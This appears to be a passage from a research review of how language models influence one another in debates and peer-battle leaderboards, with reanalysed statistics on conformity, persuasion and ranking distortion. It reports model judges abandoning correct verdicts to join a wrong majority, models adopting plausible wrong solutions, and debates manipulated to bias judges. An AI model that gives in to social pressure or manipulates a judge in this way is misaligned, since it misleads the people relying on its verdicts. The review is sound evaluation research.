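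In both studies by Blevins, a model talks with a person or continues a person's lines. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, come closer to a contest by having GPT-4o talk to itself. They gave it 17 different ways of speaking and had pairs of the resulting speakers discuss what makes a good day. A speaker was more likely to use a grammar rule in the second half of a conversation if its own partner, rather than a speaker in another conversation, had used that rule in the first half. The effect was nearly as large as in recorded telephone calls between people (coefficients of 0.198 and 0.228 in the same kind of statistical model).

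Kandra and colleagues then followed one pair through 506 conversations and found that their grammar grew steadily more alike. This result is weaker than the first, because both speakers may have been drifting from their assigned manner back to GPT-4o's usual one, which would make them more alike even if neither influenced the other. The first result doesn't have this problem, since such a drift would also make speakers in separate conversations more alike.

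These findings make it quite plausible that Claude-3-Haiku picked up its role-play style from Command R+, as Zhao and colleagues believed. They also make the change less impressive, because models match the style around them even without instructions or anything to win. The imitation therefore needs neither a strategy nor a judgement that the other style is better. But the studies measured grammar, length and word choice, and a character's voice involves more than these. A useful experiment would give Claude-3-Haiku an opponent whose style is wrong for the role. If it copied that style too, it would be matching its context, whereas if it copied only the suitable style, it would be using the opponent's answer to understand the task.

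### Four versions of the second round

Answers are easier to study than style because researchers can ask the same question twice and vary what the model reads in between. Four versions of the second round can be ordered so that each adds another possible reason for the model to change its answer.

| What the model reads before answering again | New reason for a change |
|---|---|
| A request to look again, with nothing from other models | A second-pass effect |
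| Random answers presented as other models' answers | Following a stated answer that carries no information |
| Other models' real answers, without reasons | Following answers that may be right |
| Other models' real answers with their reasons | Being convinced by an argument, or by the look of one |

The second and third versions separate conformity from persuasion, although following a real majority can be sensible. If six colleagues who are usually right all think someone is wrong, their agreement is evidence even before they explain why.

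Shu ran all four with a panel of seven judge models from seven companies, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Kimi-K2.6. The judges decided whether computer programs were correct, which Shu could check by running the programs on a full set of tests. The judges first gave their verdicts without seeing one another's. In each of three further rounds, every judge read the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again.

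Every judge gave a readable verdict in every round on 291 programs. The judges were unanimous on 39.5% of these programs before the debate, 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. They changed 11.8% of their individual verdicts in the first round and 0.7% in the second.

The comparison with the other versions covers 280 programs. The last two percentages in the middle column follow from the published shares.

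| Second round | Unanimous verdicts | Share of the rise under full debate |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind verdicts) | 43.2% | – |
| Second look alone | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random labels | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Real labels only | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Full debate | 93.9% | 100% |

Having the judges review the programs a second time, without seeing each other's verdicts, produced four-fifths of the rise in agreement. Most of the programs were correct, so a judge that corrected a wrongful rejection would move towards the others.

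The result with random labels is harder to interpret. Shu reports that 89.5% of the changes went towards the majority of the random labels, and concludes that the labels steered the judges. However, each label had an 82% chance of reading "correct". A judge saw six of them, and unless they were tied, the majority read "correct" about 99% of the time. A judge that was going to change its verdict to "correct" anyway would therefore nearly always appear to follow the majority. Labels with an even chance of reading "correct" or "incorrect" would be a much better test. In the real debate, 96.3% of changes went towards the majority of the other judges, but the same doubt applies because that majority was usually right.

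The sample is also easier than the one Shu started with. More than half of the original 600 programs were excluded because some judge's response was unreadable, usually Doubao-Seed-1.6's. The judges had split four to three on 31.1% of the programs lost in the first round, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Leaving out Doubao-Seed-1.6 hardly changed the result, and unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. But the judges might not agree as much after a second look at programs that really divide them.

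### How often models change their minds alone

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied three of the four versions to individual answers instead of whole panels. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. Where they disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate runs that all started from its first answer. It was asked to reconsider in one run, saw the others' answers in another, and saw those answers with reasons in the third.

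The copies changed 37.0% of their answers when they saw nothing from each other, 46.9% when they saw only each other's answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasons. Without the first condition, researchers would have attributed all of the 50.6% to debate.

To isolate conformity, Hao and colleagues looked only at cases in which a copy had kept its answer in the run without peers. In 29.3% of these, the copy switched to another copy's answer after seeing the bare answers. This figure could still overstate conformity. GPT-4o doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt, even with the randomness setting at zero, so a copy that kept its answer once might have changed it on another try. In a check on 198 difficult science questions, pairs of answers to identical requests differed 22.4% of the time.

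The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answers. On those science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when given a neutral instruction to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The rate also varies between models. On the main set of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Researchers therefore need to measure the second-pass effect for each model and prompt rather than borrow a figure from another study.

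### Reasons and bare answers

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what happens when a model changes its answer. They had each of three small open models debate with two copies of itself on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. Their matched control, called reflection, removed the other copies' responses.

Whenever a copy changed its answer, the team returned to the point where the copy had read the latest messages but not yet written any reasoning, and made it choose an answer immediately.

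| Model | Changes already fixed, debate | Changes already fixed, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two-thirds of the changes made in debate, then, the model had settled on its new answer before it wrote any explanation. The reasoning that follows may be a justification rather than the way the model reached its answer, although anyone reading the transcript would think the reasoning came first.

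The models may still have taken the arguments into account, because a model processes the other copies' reasoning as it reads, and an argument could convince it before it starts to write. The gap between debate and reflection may also arise simply because debate gives the model a particular alternative, whereas in reflection it has to come up with a new answer itself. The copies also picked their words with a good deal of randomness, and no earlier reading could predict a change that came from chance.

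To find out which part of a message had the influence, Batra and colleagues split the other copies' responses into the final answer and the reasoning. They measured how far each part moved the model from its previous answer X towards the other copy's answer Y, using

m = log p(Y) − log p(X),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer. On Qwen3.5-9B, the bare answer raised m by 0.59 and the reasoning without the final answer raised it by 1.31. Since these are logarithms, the bare answer multiplied the odds of Y over X by about 1.8, and the reasoning by about 3.7.

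Reasoning had the larger effect in all three subject areas, and also on Gemma-4-E4B. But the team removed only the line that states the final answer, and a reader can usually tell from three sentences of working that lead to option C that the writer chose C. The effect of the reasoning therefore probably includes some of the effect of the answer.

Shu found that showing real labels increased agreement somewhat more than adding excerpts of reasoning did. After a second look alone, 46 of the 280 programs still lacked a unanimous verdict. Showing the real labels cut this number by 17, to 29, and adding the reasoning cut it by another 12, to 17. The headline figures suggest a much larger difference. Real labels alone accounted for 91.5% of the rise in agreement and the reasoning added only 4.3 percentage points, but most of that 91.5% came from the second look.

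Differences in design could explain the rest. Shu's judges read six verdicts, effectively a vote, with short excerpts that may have ended before the decisive point. The copies in the study by Batra and colleagues read two complete responses. The studies also measure different outcomes. A panel becomes unanimous only when its last dissenter gives way, while m measures a shift in preference even if the model keeps its answer. Reasoning could therefore shift many preferences but make few panels unanimous. To settle this, researchers would have to vary the length of the reasoning and the number of other models in one experiment, and use both measures.

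The two studies differ more on the effect of a second look without debate. In Shu's experiment, the number of split panels that became unanimous was only about a quarter higher after full debate than after a second look alone. Batra and colleagues found that, on questions that first divided the three copies, debate produced unanimity between 2.1 and 2.7 times as often as a second look did. Randomness is the most likely explanation. Shu set it to zero and asked yes-or-no questions about mostly correct programs, so the judges had an obvious answer to agree on. Batra and colleagues set it much higher, and some of their moral questions have no agreed answer, so copies thinking alone would keep giving different answers.

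Text may also persuade a model just by looking like an argument. Hao and colleagues had another model argue for a wrong answer and varied what accompanied that answer. The percentages show how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
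| General text that doesn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong solution | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o followed empty text more often than a plain claim, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed it less often, as if a poor argument counted against the answer. All three models followed a plausible wrong solution most often. The team chose questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of being misled, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary debates. But the differences between the rows show that the models responded to the content of an argument and still failed to detect that it was wrong.

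### More agreement without many more correct answers

Debate made models' answers only slightly more accurate, which is less than we would expect if they mainly learned from each other's arguments. In Shu's panel, the majority was right on 91.8% of programs before the debate and 92.4% after it. Hao and colleagues found that on the questions that divided copies of GPT-4o, individual copies were right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading the others' reasons. But the majority vote over all the questions was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, and the debate used 57% more text.

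The errors became harder to spot in Shu's debate because judges stopped dissenting from them. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and no judge dissented on any of them. One judge that had correctly found a bug gave in, evidently because it was outnumbered, and wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

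Batra and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared debate with reflection. All three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate, by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.6 for Gemma-4-E4B and 7.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. Compared with a simple vote on the first answers, debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B. The gain for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.5 points and uncertain. When a group started with two copies against one and ended unanimous, it chose the original pair's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

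Using the formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges, Batra and colleagues estimated that after twelve rounds of debate, three copies counted as barely more than one independent vote (between 1.02 and 1.07) on questions where they had initially disagreed. Three copies reflecting alone counted as between 1.70 and 2.10 votes.

### Stubborn and compliant models

Whether a model changes its answer after reading another's depends heavily on which model is reading. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on three tasks, including deciding whether a short text is sarcastic. A listener gave a label, read a speaker's opposing label and explanation, and then chose again. The influence score is the rise in the probability that the listener gives the speaker's label, so 0 means no effect and 1 means the listener always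 switches.

The scores varied about twice as much between listeners as between speakers, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10. Gemma-3-27B nearly always gave the same label when asked repeatedly on its own, yet it was the most easily influenced listener on every task, with average scores of 0.78 to 0.89. A model's consistency on its own is therefore a poor guide to how easily it will change its answer when another model disagrees.

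Laustsen and colleagues did not test listeners reconsidering alone, so their scores may include the effect of answering a second time. Listeners almost never changed a label when the speaker agreed with them, which makes a large effect less likely, although agreement could itself discourage a change.

Two of their other tests suggest that a model's own earlier text helps it to resist influence. On the sarcasm task, Llama-3.3-70B had little influence on Qwen-2.5-72B, with a score of 0.13. The score rose to 0.76 when the team removed Qwen's first answer from its context, and to 0.53 when they removed both explanations but kept both labels. When Llama was the listener, the first change had almost no effect and the second made it slightly harder to influence. For Qwen, at least, the explanations did more to help it resist than to persuade it. Similarly, Batra and colleagues found that all three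 of their models gave the same text more weight when the prompt presented it as their own previous response.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, found that the same model can resist or follow another's answer, depending on when it first sees that answer. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. In one format, two models each gave a verdict before reading the other's.

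| Pair | How often each changed its first verdict |
|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict in one format. In the other, the models took turns, so the second could read the first one's verdict before giving its own. GPT-4.1 agreed immediately in nearly 90% of disputes when Claude went first, while Claude agreed immediately in only about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each earlier verdict in a round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict by 9.2, compared with 5.2 for Gemini and almost exactly 1 for Claude.

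GPT-4.1 seems to have defended its verdict if it had already given one, and followed the other model if it hadn't. This fits what happened when Qwen could no longer see its first answer. In a contest, a model that reads its opponent before answering may therefore adopt much more of what its opponent says than a model that has already answered. Counting changes of answer would miss this, because the model that reads first has no earlier answer to change.

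### From cooperation to winning and losing

None of these experiments had a winner, so conclusions about contests that a model can win or lose are inferences. The closest evidence comes from a variation in which Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to prioritize convincing the opponent. The models then changed their verdicts less often and reached agreement much less often. When the prompt weighted agreement and being right equally, all the models changed their verdicts more often. GPT-4.1 remained less flexible than the other two, so both the instructions and the model affect how readily verdicts change.

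Conformity should also be weaker in a contest between two models, because there is no majority to join. The number of models behind an answer has a large effect. When Hao and colleagues arranged for none of four other copies to be right, GPT-4o answered 5.6% of questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 14.0% with one copy right, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. However, a single speaker was enough to produce most of the large shifts that Laustsen and colleagues recorded, so a model can still be swayed without a majority.

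A second-pass effect doesn't require another model, so we should expect it in contests too, unless an instruction to win makes a model less willing to reconsider. Auto-Arena's rules give model B something like a second look, because it has to criticise A's answer before giving its own. Style matching seems the least likely to depend on the models' aims, since it appears in ordinary conversation without any instruction, but no model in the style experiments was told that it had an opponent.

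### What would count as learning

Shu, Batra, Hao and Laustsen and their colleagues each tested models by asking the same question again, so a model that copied the right answer got the same mark as one that understood it. To test for learning, researchers have to remove the opponent's text, so that the model can't look up what the opponent wrote, and then see whether the model does better on a new question.

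A model with fixed weights keeps nothing once its whole context has gone, so the test must leave it something of its own. One way is to let it write a short note at the end of the contest. Suppose that a model has wrongly counted the arrangements of LETTER, and the opponent has explained how to allow for repeated letters. The model writes its note, and the software deletes everything else. It then has to count the arrangements of COMMITTEE, which has nine letters and three pairs:

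9! / (2! × 2! × 2!) = 362,880 / 8 = 45,360.

A model that had only copied 180, the correct answer for LETTER, would get no help from it here. The note would have to contain the method, in a form that the model can apply to a different word. The researchers would also have to check that the model hadn't just copied the opponent's explanation into the note, because that would bring back the deleted text.

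The result would mean little without two comparisons. In one, the model would write its note after looking at LETTER again without an opponent. In the other, it would write its note after seeing only the correct answer. If notes written after the opponent's full explanation led to more correct answers than either of these, over many questions and several kinds of problem, the model would have learned from the explanation. If looking again worked just as well, the model would not have needed the opponent.

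An easier version would leave the opponent's explanation in the context and change only the question. Success would count as in-context learning in the usual technical sense, but it wouldn't show that the model could use the method without the explanation. Yi-34B failed even this version with BANANA.

The rock-paper-scissors experiments by Cai and colleagues, in which players had only notes on earlier games, come close to the stricter version. But those notes were about how to beat a particular opponent, not about a skill the opponent had shown them.

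The same test would work for style. After a role-play against an opponent with a convincing voice, the model would keep only its note and be given a different character to play. If it still spoke like the old character, it would have copied a voice. If it spoke like the new character from its first line, and did so more often than after a second look alone, it would have learned that role-play calls for speaking in character.

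## Can adaptation distort a ranking built from contests, and how can a test guard against it?

If a model improves its answers by reading its opponent's, its rating can depend on which opponents it faced, and two models can be ranked in the wrong order. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in a real tournament, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Auto-Arena's ranking agreed slightly better with human votes when it included the peer battles, but a rerun with newer models agreed with human votes only weakly. Neither result shows whether the models adapted, because the judges' preferences could have produced both. Fairly easy changes to a contest's design would help to separate adaptation from the judges' preferences.

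### What borrowing does to a score

In an invented example, two models have Bradley–Terry scores that differ by 1.0 when each answers alone, so the stronger one should win 73% of the time. During the contest, the weaker model reads the stronger one's answer and uses it to improve its own. If this closes a share k of the difference between them, the judges see a gap of

(1 − k) × (difference in strength).

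With k = 0.4, the apparent gap is 0.6 and the stronger model wins only 65% of the time. A rating fitted to these results will also give a gap of 0.6, because it is based only on wins and losses.

If k were the same for every model, all the gaps would shrink by the same proportion and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking could change only if some models borrow more than others. They probably do, since models in cooperative debates differed widely in how readily they changed their answers.

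Suppose three models, A, B and C, have strengths of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. B never borrows (k = 0), and C closes 70% of any gap (k = 0.7). A's k doesn't matter because A is never the weaker side.

| Pair | Difference in strength | Gap the judges see | Weaker model's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.20 | 45.0% |
| A and C | 0.4 | 0.12 | 47.0% |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.06 | 48.5% |

C does better against A than B does, yet it loses to B. If B and C each met only A, the fitted scores would put C ahead of B by 0.08. If all three pairs met equally often, B would stay ahead of C, but its lead would shrink from 0.2 to about 0.01. C does better than B against A when (1 − k) × 0.4 is less than 0.2, that is, when k is above 0.5.

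These differences are small. With 40 battles per pair, as in Auto-Arena, each percentage has a standard error of about 8 points. B and C would each need about 5,000 battles against A for the difference between 45% and 47% to reach two standard errors. In a tournament of ordinary size, luck would affect the order of such close models far more than this amount of borrowing would. Borrowing matters more when the gaps are large or the tournament is long enough for luck to average out.

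Whether the change is a distortion also depends on what the ranking is for. Someone who wants an assistant to answer questions alone needs to know the strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, and C's good results against A would mislead them. But someone building a team of models that read each other's work may care about C's ability to use a better answer. A single rating suits neither person, because it combines how well a model answers with how much it gains from an opponent.

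### Opponents in a Swiss tournament

Auto-Arena uses a Swiss system, common in chess, which pairs players of similar rank and never repeats a pairing. Each of n models meets about log₂ n opponents, rounded up. With nine models, each meets four opponents, so about 18 of the 36 possible pairs compete, and the rating formula estimates how the other pairs compare.

The formula can do this reliably only if a model's results against four opponents are a good guide to its results against the others. In the invented example, C would seem stronger than B based on C's results against A. Close pairings limit the error, because borrowing can only remove part of a gap that is already small. But even a small error can change the order of closely matched models.

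A model's place in the ranking can depend heavily on a few opponents, as it did when Llama-3-70B joined the nine models already ranked and faced four of them. Zhao and colleagues report that it first beat Qwen-1.5, which had a similar score on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and its rating rose above GPT-4's. It then lost to GPT-4, met Command R+ and Claude-3-Haiku, and settled in second place. Claude-3-Haiku reportedly learned from Command R+ in the role-play. If it borrowed more than other models did, Llama-3-70B's margin over it would understate the difference between them.

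Ratings also determine the next pairings and the choice of judges. An early rating error could therefore carry over into later rounds, although new results could correct it.

Retargeting has the opposite effect to borrowing. If a questioner finds a subject its opponent is weak in and keeps asking about it, the opponent looks worse than it would on a fair selection of questions. A difference of 1.0 might then look like 1.3, and the stronger model would win 79% of the time instead of 73%. Retargeting can also favour the weaker model if it is good at questions in the stronger model's worst subject.

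Pecher's (2026) master's thesis, *Social Reasoning in Machines*, starts from the related hypothesis that debate improves strong reasoners and makes weak ones worse. In the formula above, k would then be negative for the weaker model. Borrowing and retargeting could also cancel each other out. If one removed 0.4 from a gap and the other added 0.4, the rating would be right even though both models had changed their behaviour. An accurate ranking is therefore not evidence that models don't adapt.

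### Five percentage points on nine models

The main evidence that contests improve a ranking comes from Auto-Arena's own comparison with human votes on Chatbot Arena. Zhao and colleagues measured the match with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings of the same models:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. A correlation of 1 (or 100%) means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. With nine models, the formula reduces to 1 − Σd²/120, so we can calculate Σd² from the published correlations.

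| Version of Auto-Arena | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 91.67% | 10 |
| Without the judges' discussion | 88.33% | 14 |
| Without peer battles | 86.67% | 16 |

Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking gives a sum of 2. Moving one model two places, past two others, gives 2² + 1² + 1² = 6. So the entire benefit of the peer battles could come from one model moving two places closer to where human voters ranked it. A few different verdicts between closely matched models could produce a change of this size, though Zhao and colleagues conclude that the drop of five percentage points "proves the effectiveness of the peer battles".

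The comparison also changes how much the judges read. They read one answer from each model when there are no battles, but three answers from each, plus its criticisms and questions, when there are. A judge learns more from three answers than from one, even if the models have no effect on each other. A fairer comparison would have each model answer three questions alone, with the same total length as in a battle.

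Still, the result is mildly reassuring about borrowing. On Chatbot Arena, neither model can read the other's reply, so human votes are a reasonable measure of how well models answer alone. If borrowing had badly distorted the ranking in 2024, adding the battles should have made it match human votes less closely. Any harm from borrowing was smaller than the benefit of the extra evidence.

Auto-Arena's lead over other tests is less certain than it looks. Zhao and colleagues list six other benchmarks, the best of which is Arena-Hard at 85.71%, under a heading that refers to nine models. But none of the six figures is possible for nine models without ties. MT-Bench's 82.86% fits six models, and Arena-Hard's figure fits seven or eight. This is probably because some benchmarks had no published score for some of the models. If so, the benchmarks were compared on different groups of models.

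The choice of models can change these correlations a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues added six models to the original nine, Arena-Hard's correlation with human votes fell from 85.71% to 45.36%. MT-Bench's rose from 82.86% to 88.73%, and that of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 36.84% to 62.86%. Auto-Arena's correlation was much steadier, at 92.14% with all fifteen models, which supports the method as a whole. But there is no published figure for the fifteen models without peer battles, so the evidence that the battles themselves help comes only from the original nine.

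### The rerun with 2026 models

In 2026, Chen and colleagues reran Auto-Arena's format with the ten models from their LivingArena tournament. They added GLM-5.2 to have enough judges from other companies, then left it out of the comparison. The new ranking had almost no correlation with LivingArena's (−0.018).

They don't report how well the rerun matched human votes, but their published rankings make it possible to work this out.

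| Model | Auto-Arena rerun | Chatbot Arena | Squared difference | LivingArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2 | 9 | 49 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 8 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 9 | 3 | 36 | 2 |
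| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The squared differences in rank between the rerun and Chatbot Arena add up to 112, which gives a correlation of 1 − 6 × 112/990, or about 0.32. This is far below the original's 0.92. Three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two Gemini models, account for 101 of the 112.

The fall may reflect how close the newer models are in strength, rather than a decline in Auto-Arena. The original nine models ranged from Llama-2-70B to GPT-4-Turbo, and most reasonable tests would put models so far apart in roughly the right order. The ten newer models are within 65 points of each other on Chatbot Arena, so the first would beat the last in only 59% of votes. The last three are within two points. With differences this small, the human ranking is partly due to chance. For ten models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 0.33,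 so neither 0.32 nor −0.018 is clearly different from zero. LivingArena's ranking matched human votes only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.406.

The scores in the rerun are much more spread out, ranging from 1254 to 1635. If they are on the same scale, the first model would beat the last about 90% of the time. Even without the last model, the range is 223 points, more than three times that of the human votes. So the battles don't seem to have narrowed the gaps between the models overall, as borrowing alone would do. Retargeting could have widened the gaps, but so could judges with strong and consistent preferences. The range of the human votes may also be small because many of them concern easy questions, which all ten models answer about equally well.

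Chen and colleagues also divided the rerun by type of question. The ranking's correlation with LivingArena's was 0.552 on questions where a judge supplied a reference answer and −0.236 on the rest. Both correlations are within two standard errors of zero. The difference could mean that judges reward something other than correctness when they have no answer to check against. It could equally come from the subject matter, because the questions without reference answers include writing and role-play, which LivingArena doesn't test.

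Unlike LivingArena, Auto-Arena doesn't check the models' questions. A model might therefore gain from asking a follow-up question that has no sound answer, if the judges blame the opponent for failing it. Claude Opus 4.7 came first in the rerun but seventh in LivingArena, where many of its questions were rejected. Chen and colleagues use it as an example of how a single verdict on a debate can hide faulty questions.

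### Consistent orders

Some contests produce very orderly results. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) had eleven models debate 50 exam questions. One side defended the official answer. The other side was told that this answer was wrong, and it proposed and defended an alternative. GPT-4o judged the debates without knowing the official answer. Each pair of models debated every question twice, switching sides the second time, for 5,500 debates in all.

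If results depended strongly on which models were paired, we might expect loops, in which A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Cao and Zhao found only one marginal violation of a consistent order among 55 pairs when they combined both roles, and a few more when they counted only one role. This is good evidence that particular pairings had no strong effect, at least among models so far apart that the stronger one typically won 70% to 90% of the debates.

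But counting loops would miss the problem in the invented example. Borrowing there shrinks the stronger model's lead but never reverses it, so A still beats B and C, B still beats C, and there is no loop. To detect the distortion, researchers would have to compare each pair's results with those the fitted scores predict. The predictions would be wrong by only about 1 percentage point, while 100 debates per pair leave a standard error of up to 5 points.

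The rules also made borrowing harder than in Auto-Arena. Each model had an assigned side, so it couldn't adopt its opponent's answer without giving up its case, though it could still copy a way of arguing. Assigned sides are therefore a possible safeguard, but one model always has to argue for an answer that is probably wrong. Mistral 7B won only 10% of its debates against DeepSeek V3 even when defending the official answer. Cao and Zhao take this as a sign that debates distinguish strong models from weak ones, but it also means that the judge usually sided with the stronger model's wrong answer.

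LivingArena tests more directly whether opponents matter. In a larger tournament, Chen and colleagues had 18 models from seven companies play each other in all 153 possible pairs. They then recalculated the ratings seven times, each time leaving out one company's models. The new rankings had correlations of 0.991 to 0.999 with the original order of the remaining models, so a model's place evidently didn't depend much on any one company's models being present.

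But LivingArena's answerers never read their opponent's answers, so they had nothing to borrow. The result shows that ratings can be stable when the questioner chooses questions based on earlier results, but not that they would be as stable when each side reads the other's work. Zhao and colleagues could run the same check on Auto-Arena's existing records, though with four opponents per model, each omission would remove a large share of the evidence.

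### Judges can produce the same pattern

A judge's mistakes can look exactly like borrowing. Suppose that the weaker model learns nothing, and the stronger one deserves to win 73% of the time, but the judge names the wrong winner in 18% of battles. The stronger model's recorded share of wins is then

0.82 × 0.73 + 0.18 × 0.27 = 0.65.

A perfect judge and a weaker model with k = 0.4 give the same 65%. Researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from that pair's wins and losses alone, so they need to know how accurate the judges are or look at the answers themselves.

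Agreement between judges gives some idea of their reliability. Zhao and colleagues report it as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between individual judges in Auto-Arena averaged only 0.16 before their discussion and 0.27 afterwards. Removing the discussion lowered the ranking's match with human votes, but only by the equivalent of two swaps between neighbours (a change of 4 in the sum of squared rank differences).

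Discussion can also make verdicts worse. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave judges true or false general beliefs about a topic, then had panels read debates and discuss them. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. Auto-Arena's committee should be closer to the second case, since it contains five different models.

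Judges' errors can depend on who speaks first. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Most of those debates also included a manipulation meant to bias the judge towards one side. The gap was larger in 72 debates without it, where judges were right 75% of the time in one order and 32% in the other. Averaging the two orders would remove the advantage of speaking first, but we would still learn little about the models, because the judges would be right only slightly more than half the time.

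The direction of the bias varies, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to one side. Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges favour the second speaker when debaters take turns. They therefore had both sides write at the same time and showed the arguments to judges in both orders.

Turn order also changes what the models write. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one discuss multiple-choice questions for four rounds and then vote. They tested ten combinations of models, each with the strong model speaking first and with it speaking last. When the strong and weak models had given different answers alone, and the group settled on one of those answers, it chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The group's accuracy changed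 much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%.

The strong model was outnumbered in this cooperative discussion, so the effect may not be the same size in a contest between two models. But the result still shows why researchers can't always correct for order effects by swapping the order of a finished exchange. Swapping corrects for how the order affects a judge, but not for how it affected the models, which wrote their messages in response to what came before. To correct for that, researchers have to run the contest again with the roles reversed.

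Xu and colleagues also found that a short personality description changed which model prevailed. When the strong model spoke last, a prompt that made it less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 percentage points, and one that made it more agreeable lowered its influence by 11.1 points. How readily a model borrows from others therefore depends partly on its instructions. Two contests with the same models and questions could produce different rankings because one prompt makes the models more agreeable than the other does.

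Length can mislead researchers in a similar way. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a study of debate with model judges, describes early experiments in which it was hard to tell improvements in the method from a judge's preference for longer arguments. If a model's answers grow longer during a contest, that preference may make the model appear to have learned something.

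### Separating a model from its opponent

The simplest safeguard is to have both models answer before either reads anything from the other, and to score these first answers separately. Borrowing can't affect a ranking based on them, and comparing that ranking with the one from the whole contest would show which models gained from the exchange. Zhao and colleagues already did most of this in Auto-Arena, where judges assessed only the first answers in a version without battles. They would still need to make sure that B answers before reading A, and to publish the change for each model as well as the overall correlation.

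Judging only first answers gives the judges less evidence and doesn't show whether a model can defend what it wrote. First answers are also more vulnerable to memorisation. When Cao and Zhao trained a Llama model on the exam questions themselves, its accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, but it did worse in debates. A test without the debates would have rewarded the memorised answers, so it makes sense to report scores for both first answers and debates.

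Holding every battle twice, with the roles reversed, removes any fixed advantage of speaking first. Auto-Arena assigns the labels A and B at random, which balances them on average, but in 40 battles a model could easily be A 26 times and B 14. Running both orders makes the balance exact but doubles the cost. The cost was low in 2024: Auto-Arena's nine-model tournament cost about $45, or roughly six cents a battle, and having all 36 pairs meet in both orders would have cost about $180. Larger models and longer answers would make this more expensive now, though researchers could reduce the cost by using half as many questions.

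A complete tournament removes the luck in which opponents a model faces, but models can still borrow from those opponents. In the invented example, B would finish only about 0.01 ahead of C. Giving every model the same opponent doesn't solve this either. If that opponent were A, C would borrow from it and come out ahead of B. An opponent weaker than both B and C would avoid the problem in this example, since neither would have a better answer to borrow. But very weak opponents lose nearly every battle, which makes the stronger models hard to tell apart.

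Models can borrow less from a fixed critic than from an opponent. Every model would answer the same question and then receive the same objections, written in advance and without a sample answer. Differences in how they respond would come from the models and from chance. However, prepared objections won't fit every answer, and developers could train their models on them once they became public. A critic model that reads each answer can make more relevant objections, but the models would no longer face the same test. Neither version measures how well a model criticizes an opponent's answer, so researchers would have to score that separately.

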